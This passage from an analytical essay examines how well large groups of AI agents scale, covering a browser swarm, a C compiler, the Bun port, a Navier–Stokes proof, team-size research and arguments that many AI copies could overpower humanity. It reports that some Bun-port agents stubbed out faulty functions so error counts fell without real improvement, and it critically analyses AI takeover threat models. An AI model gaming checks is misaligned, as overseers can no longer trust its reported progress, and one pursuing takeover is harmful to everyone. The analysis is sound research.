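Agents also had to queue for shared resources on the computers they used. When hundreds of them compiled the browser at once (translated its code into a form the machine can run), they read and wrote many gigabytes a second, and the disk slowed them all down. Git, which records and merges changes to code, and Cargo, which builds programs written in Rust, both use shared locks that rarely matter to one programmer but do when hundreds of agents use the same machine. In a later run, the agents reorganised the browser into many parts that could be compiled separately.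 They then spent much less time waiting for compilation, and Lin reports several times the earlier throughput.

### Allowing temporary errors

At first, every commit had to be completely correct. One typing error could halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. Lin's group then let small errors into the shared code and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards.

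Strict checking limits throughput even without such pile-ups. If each commit has to pass a one-minute check against the latest version before the next can go in, the group can make at most 60 commits an hour, however many agents it has. Cursor's system, which allowed errors, peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour.

According to Lin, the number of errors stayed small and steady, but a steady number of errors can still mean that the program almost never works. If 5% of 1,000 hourly commits introduce an error, and each error lasts six minutes on average, about five errors are present at any moment, and one can be enough to stop the program from compiling.

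Something like this may explain what an outside programmer found two days after the first post. The programmer, embedding-shapes (2026), reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that trying to compile the browser produced 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Lin's later post suggests taking regular snapshots of the code and having an agent repair each one before release, so that synchronisation happens once per release instead of once per commit.

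Cursor repaired the build within days. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note with the same title as Lin's post, Willison (2026) describes compiling the browser and opening two websites. The pages were legible and mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign floating near a button.

### What the browser's size says about its quality

Commits are a poor measure of finished work, because a commit may add a new feature or only repair an error that another agent introduced a few minutes earlier. The project had nearly 30,000 commits by late January. Even if all of them came from the one week of continuous running, the average was below 180 an hour, far less than the peak of 1,000. When Lin writes that the final design scaled linearly, he is referring to the number of tokens.

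The nearest thing to a baseline is a browser that embedding-shapes built in three days by directing one agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed his blog well, apart from a missing image. It had 20,000 lines of code, while the browser built by Cursor's swarm of agents had about 1.6 million, or 80 times as many, but clearly didn't do 80 times as much. The comparison wasn't controlled, because a skilled person steered the single agent and the smaller browser had a narrower scope.

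In *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), Software Improvement Group, which sells the analysis tool it used, gave the browser 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built program. The architecture scored 2.1 out of 5 because the components depended too closely on each other. Such code is harder to divide among workers, since a change in one part is more likely to affect another. The agents' speed in January may therefore have made later work harder to do in parallel, although Cursor's later reorganisation shows that agents can undo some of this.

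### When every agent meets the same bug

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code.

Carlini's project had no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file with the task's name to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another. Cursor's agents had queued for one file that listed every task, whereas Carlini's had a separate lock for each task, so an agent that found a task taken could immediately start on a different one.

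The work was easy to divide while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different failure. The agents also shared the work of running the tests, since each could run a different random sample of 1% or 10% of them. If all 16 agents run independent 10% samples, about 81% of the tests run at least once. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile.

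The agents then started compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. This was a single large task, so 16 agents did no better than one. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to make the task divisible again. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the fault was in one or more of those files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead.

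Suppose the new compiler mishandles 20 of the kernel's files, each because of a different bug. If each agent tests a random 5% of the files, its selection contains one of the 20 on average, and another agent's selection has a 5% chance of containing that same file. Most agents can therefore work on different bugs, which raises the parallel fraction without changing the compiler or its bugs. Some faults were still harder to divide, because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together.

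This method requires a compiler that already works, so it would not help with a program that has no existing equivalent. A person also had to think of it. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who pointed out that a human engineer kept redesigning the tests and finding ways around such obstacles. Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the agents' working environment. The $20,000 doesn't include his time, and the project's progress depended on him while all 16 agents were stuck on one bug.

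Near the end of the compiler project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini introduced stricter checks to stop new commits from breaking existing code. Cursor had moved toward looser checks. The difference makes sense because hundreds of agents building an unfinished browser had much more to gain from uninterrupted work than 16 agents adding features to a compiler that already passed most of its tests.

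Independent tests of the compiler gave mixed results. In harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), it compiled all 2,844 C files of a Linux kernel without an error, but joining them into a working kernel failed. Carlini had acknowledged that the tool for this step was still faulty and that his own demonstration used GCC's. The compiler's version of SQLite, a widely used database program, gave correct answers but took over two hours to run a test that GCC's version finished in 10 seconds, even when built with optimisations turned off.

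Chris Lattner, who has spent much of his career building compilers, read the code and called it a competent textbook implementation, but he thought several design choices served to pass the tests and would not generalise well beyond them (Lattner 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). Carlini's agents relied on tests to choose what to work on and to work separately, so a quality that no test measured, such as the speed of the compiled programs, could easily get less attention.

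### Translating Bun in eleven days

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, had a much better test suite. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, wanted to translate its 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that was not yet public. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that up to 64 instances finished the job in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

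He began with work that couldn't be split among instances. For about three hours he and one instance discussed how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the instance turned the discussion into a written guide. Other instances then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the results in a shared table. After a trial on three files, he started the translation of all 1,448.

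The agents got in each other's way within two minutes. They all worked in one copy of the code, and some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded every unsaved change in it, including other agents' work. Giving each of the 64 agents its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner banned every Git command except those for saving a specific file, and also banned slow commands such as compiling. He then made four copies of the code, with 16 agents working in each. All the agents still shared one disk, and one slow search could freeze it for minutes.

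Because the agents were banned from compiling, none of the new code worked at first. When they did compile it, they found about 16,000 errors, which served as a list of tasks. A single check of each part of the program wrote its errors to a file, grouped by location, and the agents divided them up. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside reading of the project's history, describes a similar arrangement in which one program compiled the code and the agents read the results from a shared log. Many agents can read a list at once, but 64 simultaneous compilations would have competed for the disk.

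At this stage, the 64 instances formed 16 groups of four. In each group, one instance fixed an error, two looked for faults in the fix, and the fourth applied their suggestions. These steps had to happen in order, so the project had closer to 16 parallel streams of work than 64. The reviews were necessary because some instances had replaced faulty functions with empty ones, which reduced the number of errors without improving the program.

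Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the translation took about two of the project's 11 days. Adding agents to that stage could have saved at most two days, a speedup of about 1.2 for the whole project. Much of the remaining time went into making the tests pass. In two days of automated testing, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, too few for 64 instances to take one each.

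Commits also became less frequent. The agents made 695 in the busiest hour of 6 May but only 55 on all of 10 May, before the rate rose again. This drop doesn't measure a loss of productivity, since a late commit that fixes an obscure failure may take far more work than an early one.

Bun's results are more convincing than the browser's. Its tests were written before the port began, in a language other than Zig or Rust. They contain over a million checks, all of which passed before Sumner merged the new version. He later found 19 faults introduced by the port, and reports that his team has fixed them. Willison (2026) confirmed that Anthropic's Claude Code now includes the Rust version. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year, which compares the agents with people rather than with one instance of the same model. Gergely adds that the method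 depended on an expert engineer and very strong tests.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The largest reported group worked on mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working simultaneously and finished it 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the millions of dollars.

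OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to prove that a smooth flow always stays smooth, and others to prove that it can break down. Agents could communicate only within their own group. OpenAI later used its programming tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from every group and included them in new instructions. The successful group received such instructions, so its work was not independent of the other groups' work.

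The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. They form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one recipient, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged any. The agents also couldn't all have read every message, because at 100 tokens each, every agent would have had to read 270 million tokens. Communication must therefore have been selective, but OpenAI doesn't describe how the agents chose what to share, how they divided the proof, or whether most of them contributed to it.

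The origin of the method is also disputed. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours about other researchers' progress. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof used a method similar to that of the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies any influence from their work. A hint about which method to use could have saved the agents much searching.

Earlier in the project, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, creating a group a hundred times as large, and gave them the earlier solution to build on. It also switched them to a further trained version of the model when one became available. OpenAI reported no attempt at Navier–Stokes with the same solution and models but only 100 agents, so it is unknown how much the other 9,900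 contributed.

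## Human teams and automated AI research

Software managers ran into the limits of adding workers long before AI models could do the work. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, described these limits in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The book's best-known rule, Brooks's law, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later" (quoted in Maillart and Sornette, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, 2016).

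Two of Brooks's reasons also appear in the scaling laws: some tasks can't be divided, and a team of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. His other reason was that people who already know the project have to train newcomers, and get less of their own work done in the meantime. The scaling laws have no term for training, because they compare groups that are already in place.

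Suppose four programmers have eight person-months of work left, so they need two more months. Their manager adds four newcomers, who each need a month of one-to-one training, so nobody makes progress on the project in the first month. In the second, eight people do the remaining eight person-months, and the project finishes when it would have finished without the newcomers. Any further loss, such as time spent coordinating among 28 pairs of people instead of 6, would make it later. If 20 person-months had been left, the original team would have needed five months and the larger one three and a half. On these assumptions, newcomers help only if the project has more than two months to run, but managers often add people when the deadline is close.

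Brooks recommended "surgical" teams, in which a few specialists make most of the changes to the code and the others support them. The general evidence on team size is less clear-cut than his law. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) reports that two reviews, each covering about a hundred publications, found larger teams somewhat less productive per person, while a study of industrial projects mostly found no significant effect.

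### Opposite results from open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and a record of who changed what and when. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 open-source projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of commits in each period with the number of developers who made them. On average, commits grew in proportion to the number of active developers raised to the power of 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits.

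One possible explanation is that commits prompt other commits, for example when someone fixes a bug in a colleague's new code. Another is that a few developers make most of the commits. Suppose the chance that a developer makes more than r commits is proportional to 1/r^μ. The most productive of c developers then typically makes around c^(1/μ) commits, which is c^(4/3) if μ is 3/4. When μ is below 1, the most productive developers account for most of the total, so the total grows at the same rate. A larger group then produces more per person only because it is more likely to include someone exceptionally productive.

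Busy periods might also produce this pattern. Just before a release, regular developers may commit more than usual and occasional ones may join in. Output per active developer would then be highest when many developers are active, even if having more colleagues did not make anyone more productive.

Ingo Scholtes and two colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2016. They studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total, and defined a team as everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. Maillart and Sornette report that commits per team member fell as team size to the power of −0.75. Total commits therefore grew only as team size to the power of 0.25, so doubling a team added about 19%. Commits per *active* developer fell much more slowly, with an exponent of −0.24. Most of the decline seems to come from a smaller share of the team being active in any week, rather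 than from active developers doing less.

Scholtes's group also studied how often developers had to edit each other's code. In the projects where productivity fell fastest, the number of colleagues whose work each developer had to build on tended to grow fastest. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) treats such links as a rough measure of coordination cost and cites growing coordination as one cause of the decline.

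Maillart and Sornette replied that Scholtes's group had chosen only large projects, whereas output grows faster than the team only when at most 30 to 50 people are working at once. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying both methods to both sets of projects. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than the team.

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
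|---|---|---|
| Sornette's, as published | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, without the filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, as published | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of method matters more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette's group had apparently averaged only the statistically significant results, which tends to exclude periods when output hardly rose with team size. Scholtes's group had included the first months of each project, when a few founders often upload code they wrote before the project became public. This makes small teams look very productive.

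After both corrections, output still grew faster than the team in about 85% of all the projects by one method and in 37% by the other. Some of this gap may come from the different definitions of a team, whose effect Gut and Goldman did not test separately. They also cite a later study that found slight gains per person in teams of fewer than 20 and losses in larger ones, so the two groups may each be right about a different range of team sizes.

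Another cited study measures how evenly a team shares its work. If one of ten people does 91% and the others do 1% each, the team's *effective size* is only about 1.6. Among small projects, those with a low effective size were more productive, which fits Brooks's idea of a surgical team. None of these studies measured a speedup, because nobody gave the same job to teams of different sizes.

### Researchers who step on each other's toes

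Economists use a simpler formula for research, in which L researchers produce an annual output proportional to L^λ. An exponent λ below 1 represents the "stepping on toes" effect, in which people working at the same time duplicate each other's work or compete for the same ideas. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times the output, so each produces a tenth as much as before.

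The speedup in the economists' formula has neither a ceiling nor a peak. With λ = 0.5, the formula gives a tenfold speedup for 100 workers, as does Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 9.1%. For 10,000 workers, it gives a speedup of 100, while Amdahl's law gives 11. Data from groups of up to 100 workers might not distinguish the two.

The value of λ is hard to determine from the history of a field. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a standard model in which progress also depends on what researchers have already discovered. Let A be *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Apart from a constant factor, its growth rate is

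g = L^λ / A^β

Here β measures how much harder further improvements become as efficiency rises. If progress is steady, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. Writing g_L for the growth rate of L, this means that λ × g_L = β × g, so

λ/β = g / g_L

The history of steady progress therefore determines only the ratio of λ to β. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1. This is consistent with both λ = β = 0.25 and λ = β = 1. The table shows what would happen if efficiency were tripling each year and the number of researchers suddenly grew a hundredfold, then stayed constant.

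| λ and β | Immediate gain in the rate of progress | Growth in efficiency over the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 12 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 42 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 111 times |

These figures show how much the consequences can differ even when the past data are identical. They are not forecasts, because the formula leaves out computing power. The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 2.5 times a year, for the largest models, to 10 times a year. If research effort tripled each year, the ratio would be between 0.8 and 2.1.

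The open-source studies don't settle the question either. If their exponents are read as values of λ, Sornette's group found 1.33 and Scholtes's group found 0.25. It would be better to vary the number of researchers while keeping everything else the same. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run such experiments, or at least ask managers how much more progress their companies would make with twice as many researchers and the same computing power. An answer of 1.4 times would imply a λ of about 0.5.

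### Where automated AI research has to wait

AI research includes writing code, running experiments, training models, deciding what to try and checking results. Adding AI instances would speed up some of these activities much more than others.

Coding has changed more than any other part of AI research so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, its technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If only coding became eight times as fast, the component form of Amdahl's law would give a fourfold gain only if coding had taken 86% of their time. If coding had taken half their time, the gain would be 1.8-fold. Claude may have sped up other work too, but Cunningham and colleagues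 think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

There are good reasons to doubt such estimates. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) cites a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks with or without AI tools. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. That was in early 2025, and the tools have improved greatly since. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but these are also self-reports.

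Experiments share a limited supply of accelerators. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other preliminary training, and 10% on the final training of released models. Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators and each experiment needs 500 of them for a day. It can run 20 experiments a day, whether 50 or 5,000 researchers are proposing them. Automated researchers also run on accelerators, and if they occupy a fifth of the supply, the company can run only 16 experiments a day. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

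Training runs also take time that additional researchers can't remove. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this as a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. For example, suppose a company needs three months of research and then three months of training and testing to develop a new model. If research became instantaneous, the company could produce at most four generations a year instead of two. Researchers can start on the next model while the current one is training, but they have to work without its help.

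It is less clear whether choosing research directions will remain a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In other studies they cite, experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly, but AI systems attempting whole projects had weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

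Progress may also be uneven. If AI researchers can improve only one of two processes that each account for half the cost of training a model, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress of this kind to end when the other process becomes the bottleneck. They think AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test.

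### The queue for human review

Review is the stage with the most evidence of a queue. Developers normally submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. AI was eventually writing about 90% of pull requests, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

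After the company gave this instruction, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to approval, and received about 9% more comments. These figures compare changes by the same author in the same month and adjust for the size of the change. The company eventually kept up by sending many changes to AI reviewers or approving them automatically, rather than by speeding up human review.

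This doesn't seem to have caused an immediate rise in obvious mistakes, since the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, so this measure could miss faults that appear later or make the code harder to understand.

Open-source AI research also shows signs of less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. Those with traces of AI authorship were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to have a formal review by another person. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects active throughout the period, it fell only to about 40%, so part of the decline came from changes in which projects were active. People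 also left fewer comments per line of code on all kinds of changes, including those with no trace of AI.

Software developers disagree about whether to keep human review. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one side sees it as the bottleneck that keeps companies from benefiting from faster coding. The software company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to agents. The other side wants people to remain accountable at every step, but overloaded reviewers may get tired and approve changes they have barely read. If that happens, their review slows the work without providing much of a check.

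### Does computing power cap the gain?

The main dispute about automated AI research is how much adding researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. Those who expect a cap on progress argue that researchers need accelerators to test their ideas. Some improvements may also be useful only with more computing power. In an extreme model described by Cunningham and colleagues, A is algorithmic efficiency, T is the computing power used for training, and a system's capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect.

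People who doubt there is a firm cap reply that a larger or better research staff can use the same chips more effectively by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and writing more efficient programs. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same chips can run more experiments of that size. This helps less if useful experiments must grow with the largest models, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether they must.

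Three formulas can express the disagreement. Let L and E be research labour and experimental computing power as multiples of today's levels, so both start at 1, and let R be total research effort.

Easily substituted: R = (½√L + ½√E)²

Intermediate: R = √(L × E)

Hard to substitute: R = 1 / (½/L + ½/E)

| Research labour, with unchanged computing power | Easily substituted | Intermediate | Hard to substitute |
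|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

With E fixed at 1, the last formula is Amdahl's law with a parallel fraction of one half. Computing power acts as the serial part, so adding researchers cannot more than double the effort.

If labour and computing power both triple, R triples in all three cases. The two have grown at similar rates, so past growth is weak evidence of how well one can substitute for the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They also cite a study that tried to measure the substitution from companies' responses to changes in relative prices, but its results were inconclusive.

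The intermediate formula assumes equal shares of spending. If companies minimise costs, the exponent on labour equals labour's share of spending. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply research effort by only 4.6. Duplicated work could reduce the gain further, since λ applies to the total effort.

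The supply of computing power can also grow, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which can pay for more chips. But building factories and data centres takes time, so this loop is probably slower than improving algorithms on existing chips.

### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could accelerate without more human staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On past trends, multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. They put the return to research at 1, so a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

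They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. If the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic were real, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. A twofold gain would give only 4% per point.

The comparison between 9% and 15% is sensitive to the growth rates used. If algorithmic efficiency had grown tenfold a year while research effort tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%. The fourfold estimate would then exceed the threshold, but a twofold estimate would still fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and expect the gain per point to increase as AI takes over more of the research.

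Their model can also be used to compare better instances with more instances. They infer from older studies that one extra point on the index is worth as much as having 1.16 to 1.35 times as many instances. Ten points would be worth as much as having 4.5 to 20 times as many. Those studies used different tasks and generations of models, so the range could easily be wrong for current research.

### The novelty bottleneck

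In Liang's model, people rather than chips limit the gain. A task consists of many decisions, and the agent can't infer what the user wants for a fixed share of them. A person has to make these novel decisions, check the agent's work and correct its errors, so doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort. A better agent reduces the effort per decision, but human effort still grows in proportion to the task unless the agent needs no help.

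Liang extends this to teams of people who each direct agents. Let H be the total human work and k the time that each additional person costs the team. The project takes

T(N) = H/N + kN

and the best team size is √(H/k). In Liang's example without AI, H is 5,000 and k is 0.5, so the best team has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, H falls to 500. But k rises to 1.5, because everyone produces more that colleagues have to integrate. The best team then has 18 people and takes 55 units of time. Most of this reduction in team size comes from there being less human work to share. If only k had changed, the best size would have been 58.

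Liang chose the parameters that produce these figures, and the paper's simulations confirm only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The model can't show whether AI instances could make novel decisions themselves, because it assigns those decisions to people. Liang's claim that new insights in AI research must come one after another is also an assumption, and researchers can often pursue different insights in parallel.

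The model predicts that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or is almost zero, with no middle ground. Liang accepts that this is the prediction most likely to be wrong. Human effort could grow more slowly than the task if one high-level instruction settles many later decisions, or if an agent learns a user's preferences during the task. The model is therefore most useful for jobs in which people must keep reacting to intermediate results.

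### What copying a worker saves

Copies don't need time to learn the project, which is the delay that makes Brooks's law most severe. If the four programmers with eight person-months of work left could copy themselves, with everything they knew about the project, all eight would start work immediately. They would finish in one month instead of two, not counting the time needed to divide the work and combine the results. A company using AI instances also doesn't have to recruit people or wait years for them to be educated, and it can stop running the instances when the job ends.

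Copying also changes the role of exceptional workers. In the explanation based on unequal contributions, a larger open-source team does better because it is more likely to include someone very productive. A company that finds a very productive AI model can use it for every worker. Output per worker then starts higher, but adding copies doesn't increase the chance of finding a better worker.

The savings are smaller when an instance starts without the project's history. A person who joins a project learns about it once and remembers much of it for months, but each fresh instance has to read the relevant code, plans and earlier findings again. If that material is 100,000 tokens long, it fills half of a 200,000-token context window, and a thousand instances have to read 100 million tokens between them. Time is a smaller problem, since an instance that reads 15,000 tokens a second finishes in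 about seven seconds. Forking each instance from an experienced one preserves what written notes leave out, but it also copies the entire context, which leaves less room for new work.

Shared errors are probably a greater problem in research than in routine coding, where a test can reject a faulty program. If a hundred copies of a model all underestimate the same promising idea, they might all skip the experiment that would prove them wrong. People trained in different places also share fashions and blind spots, but their judgements probably vary more than those of identical models. A lead instance can assign each copy a different research direction, but it chooses those directions with the same biases.

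## Whether more copies mean proportionally more power

Some writers argue that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. The argument depends on how far the copies' efforts add up, which the scaling laws limit much more for some kinds of work than for others.

### The argument from numbers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, outlines them. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything today. It is best at tasks that can be broken into parts.

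Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) discusses software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. Someone could copy one saved state of such a mind billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) made a general argument of this kind about AI. He set aside why AI systems would want to defeat humanity and supposed that they were coordinating to do it. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computers used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expected the copies to earn money to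 buy more hardware, which could quickly raise their number to billions. Wiblin and Harris's interview with him, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), has a section on an "AI population explosion".

In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei made a similar comparison, asking about a "country of geniuses" with, say, 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. According to Fortune (2026), he predicts that computing clusters will by then be able to run millions of instances, each at superhuman speed. Unlike Karnofsky's comparison, which needs only numbers, Amodei's also relies on ability and speed.

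The argument from numbers has three premises:

1. Someone can run a very large number of copies.
2. The copies' efforts add up, so a million of them can achieve about a million times as much as one.
3. The total exceeds what their opponents can muster.

Karnofsky gives detailed support for the number of copies but very little for the claim that their efforts add up. He writes that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". In a footnote, he suggests that AI systems could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. This shows that they could communicate, but not how much of their time communicating would take.

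### How many copies there could be

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies no longer looks far-fetched. Li and Bye estimate 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents, based on projected chip supply. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a fixed budget buys more work each year.

However, several companies run these agents for many different customers, so the argument holds only if one group controls a large share of them or copies from different companies cooperate. Karnofsky considers the objection that AI systems controlled by different people would balance each other. He replies that this wouldn't help people if the systems all had goals that conflicted with ours and were willing to work together. That is true, but it assumes that the systems would cooperate, which is the point in dispute.

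The number of copies also doesn't measure what they can do. For example, Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI covers only the narrow set of tasks that AI systems could already do.

### Shared goals and separate knowledge

Shulman expected copies to work well together because they would start with the same motives. Human organisations need contracts, supervision and courts partly because their members have interests of their own. But copies might develop different values through different experiences, so Shulman proposed deleting each one after it had worked briefly and replacing it with a fresh copy of the original.

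In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson answered that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". The coding agents that overwrote each other's files are evidence for this, since they had the same weights and the same goal. A group whose members agreed about everything would still have contention and coherency costs.

Hanson also thinks that shared values may be hard to maintain in a large system, because its parts adapt to different circumstances. Replacing copies often would limit this divergence, but a deleted copy's knowledge is lost unless the copy has written it down or someone has saved its state. If two copies have learned different things, it may be hard to merge them into one mind that knows both. Hanson concludes that copying might make organisations somewhat larger, but not enough to produce one organisation that runs the world. Both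 he and Shulman were writing about emulated brains, and neither had evidence from experiments with copies.

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is much more optimistic about merging. It describes a central AI that would send out specialised copies of itself and reabsorb what they learn. The copies would exchange internal representations instead of words, with "approximately no miscommunication". Patel thinks there is only a 25% chance that the essay is roughly right about how such firms will work.

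Better communication would make each exchange shorter and more accurate, but the central AI would still have to take in what all the copies found. Zarov and colleagues assumed that an instance reads 15,000 tokens per second and writes 50. At those speeds, one instance can read everything that 300 others write. If a million were writing, it could read only about one token in 3,300.

The central AI could also train further on the copies' records, with the computation split across many chips. This might work well for skills that stay useful for months, such as negotiating with suppliers, but it would be a slow way to tell a million copies about a change of plan made the same day.

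### One team of a million, or many teams

One tightly coupled team could keep gaining speed up to a million members only if κ were about 10⁻¹². In the 100-hour survey, each instance would then have about a third of a microsecond for each colleague. Reading a single token takes 67 microseconds at the speed above, about 200 times as long. Even with κ that small, the survey's σ of 0.1 would limit the team to ten times the speed of one instance.

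κ is a fraction of the time one worker would need for the whole job, so it shrinks as the job grows. But if each member still needs 6 minutes with every other member, each of a million members spends more than 11 years exchanging updates. That could be worthwhile only for a job that would take one worker millions of years.

A million instances therefore have to work in many nearly independent teams. The table shows what they could do with the survey's σ of 0.1 and κ of 0.001 if the teams shared nothing and there were always more surveys to write.

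| Instances per team | Hours per survey | Combined output, in independent instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 704,000 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 503,000 |
| 30 | 15.9 | 210,000 |
| 90 | 19.9 | 56,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,010 | 0.001 |

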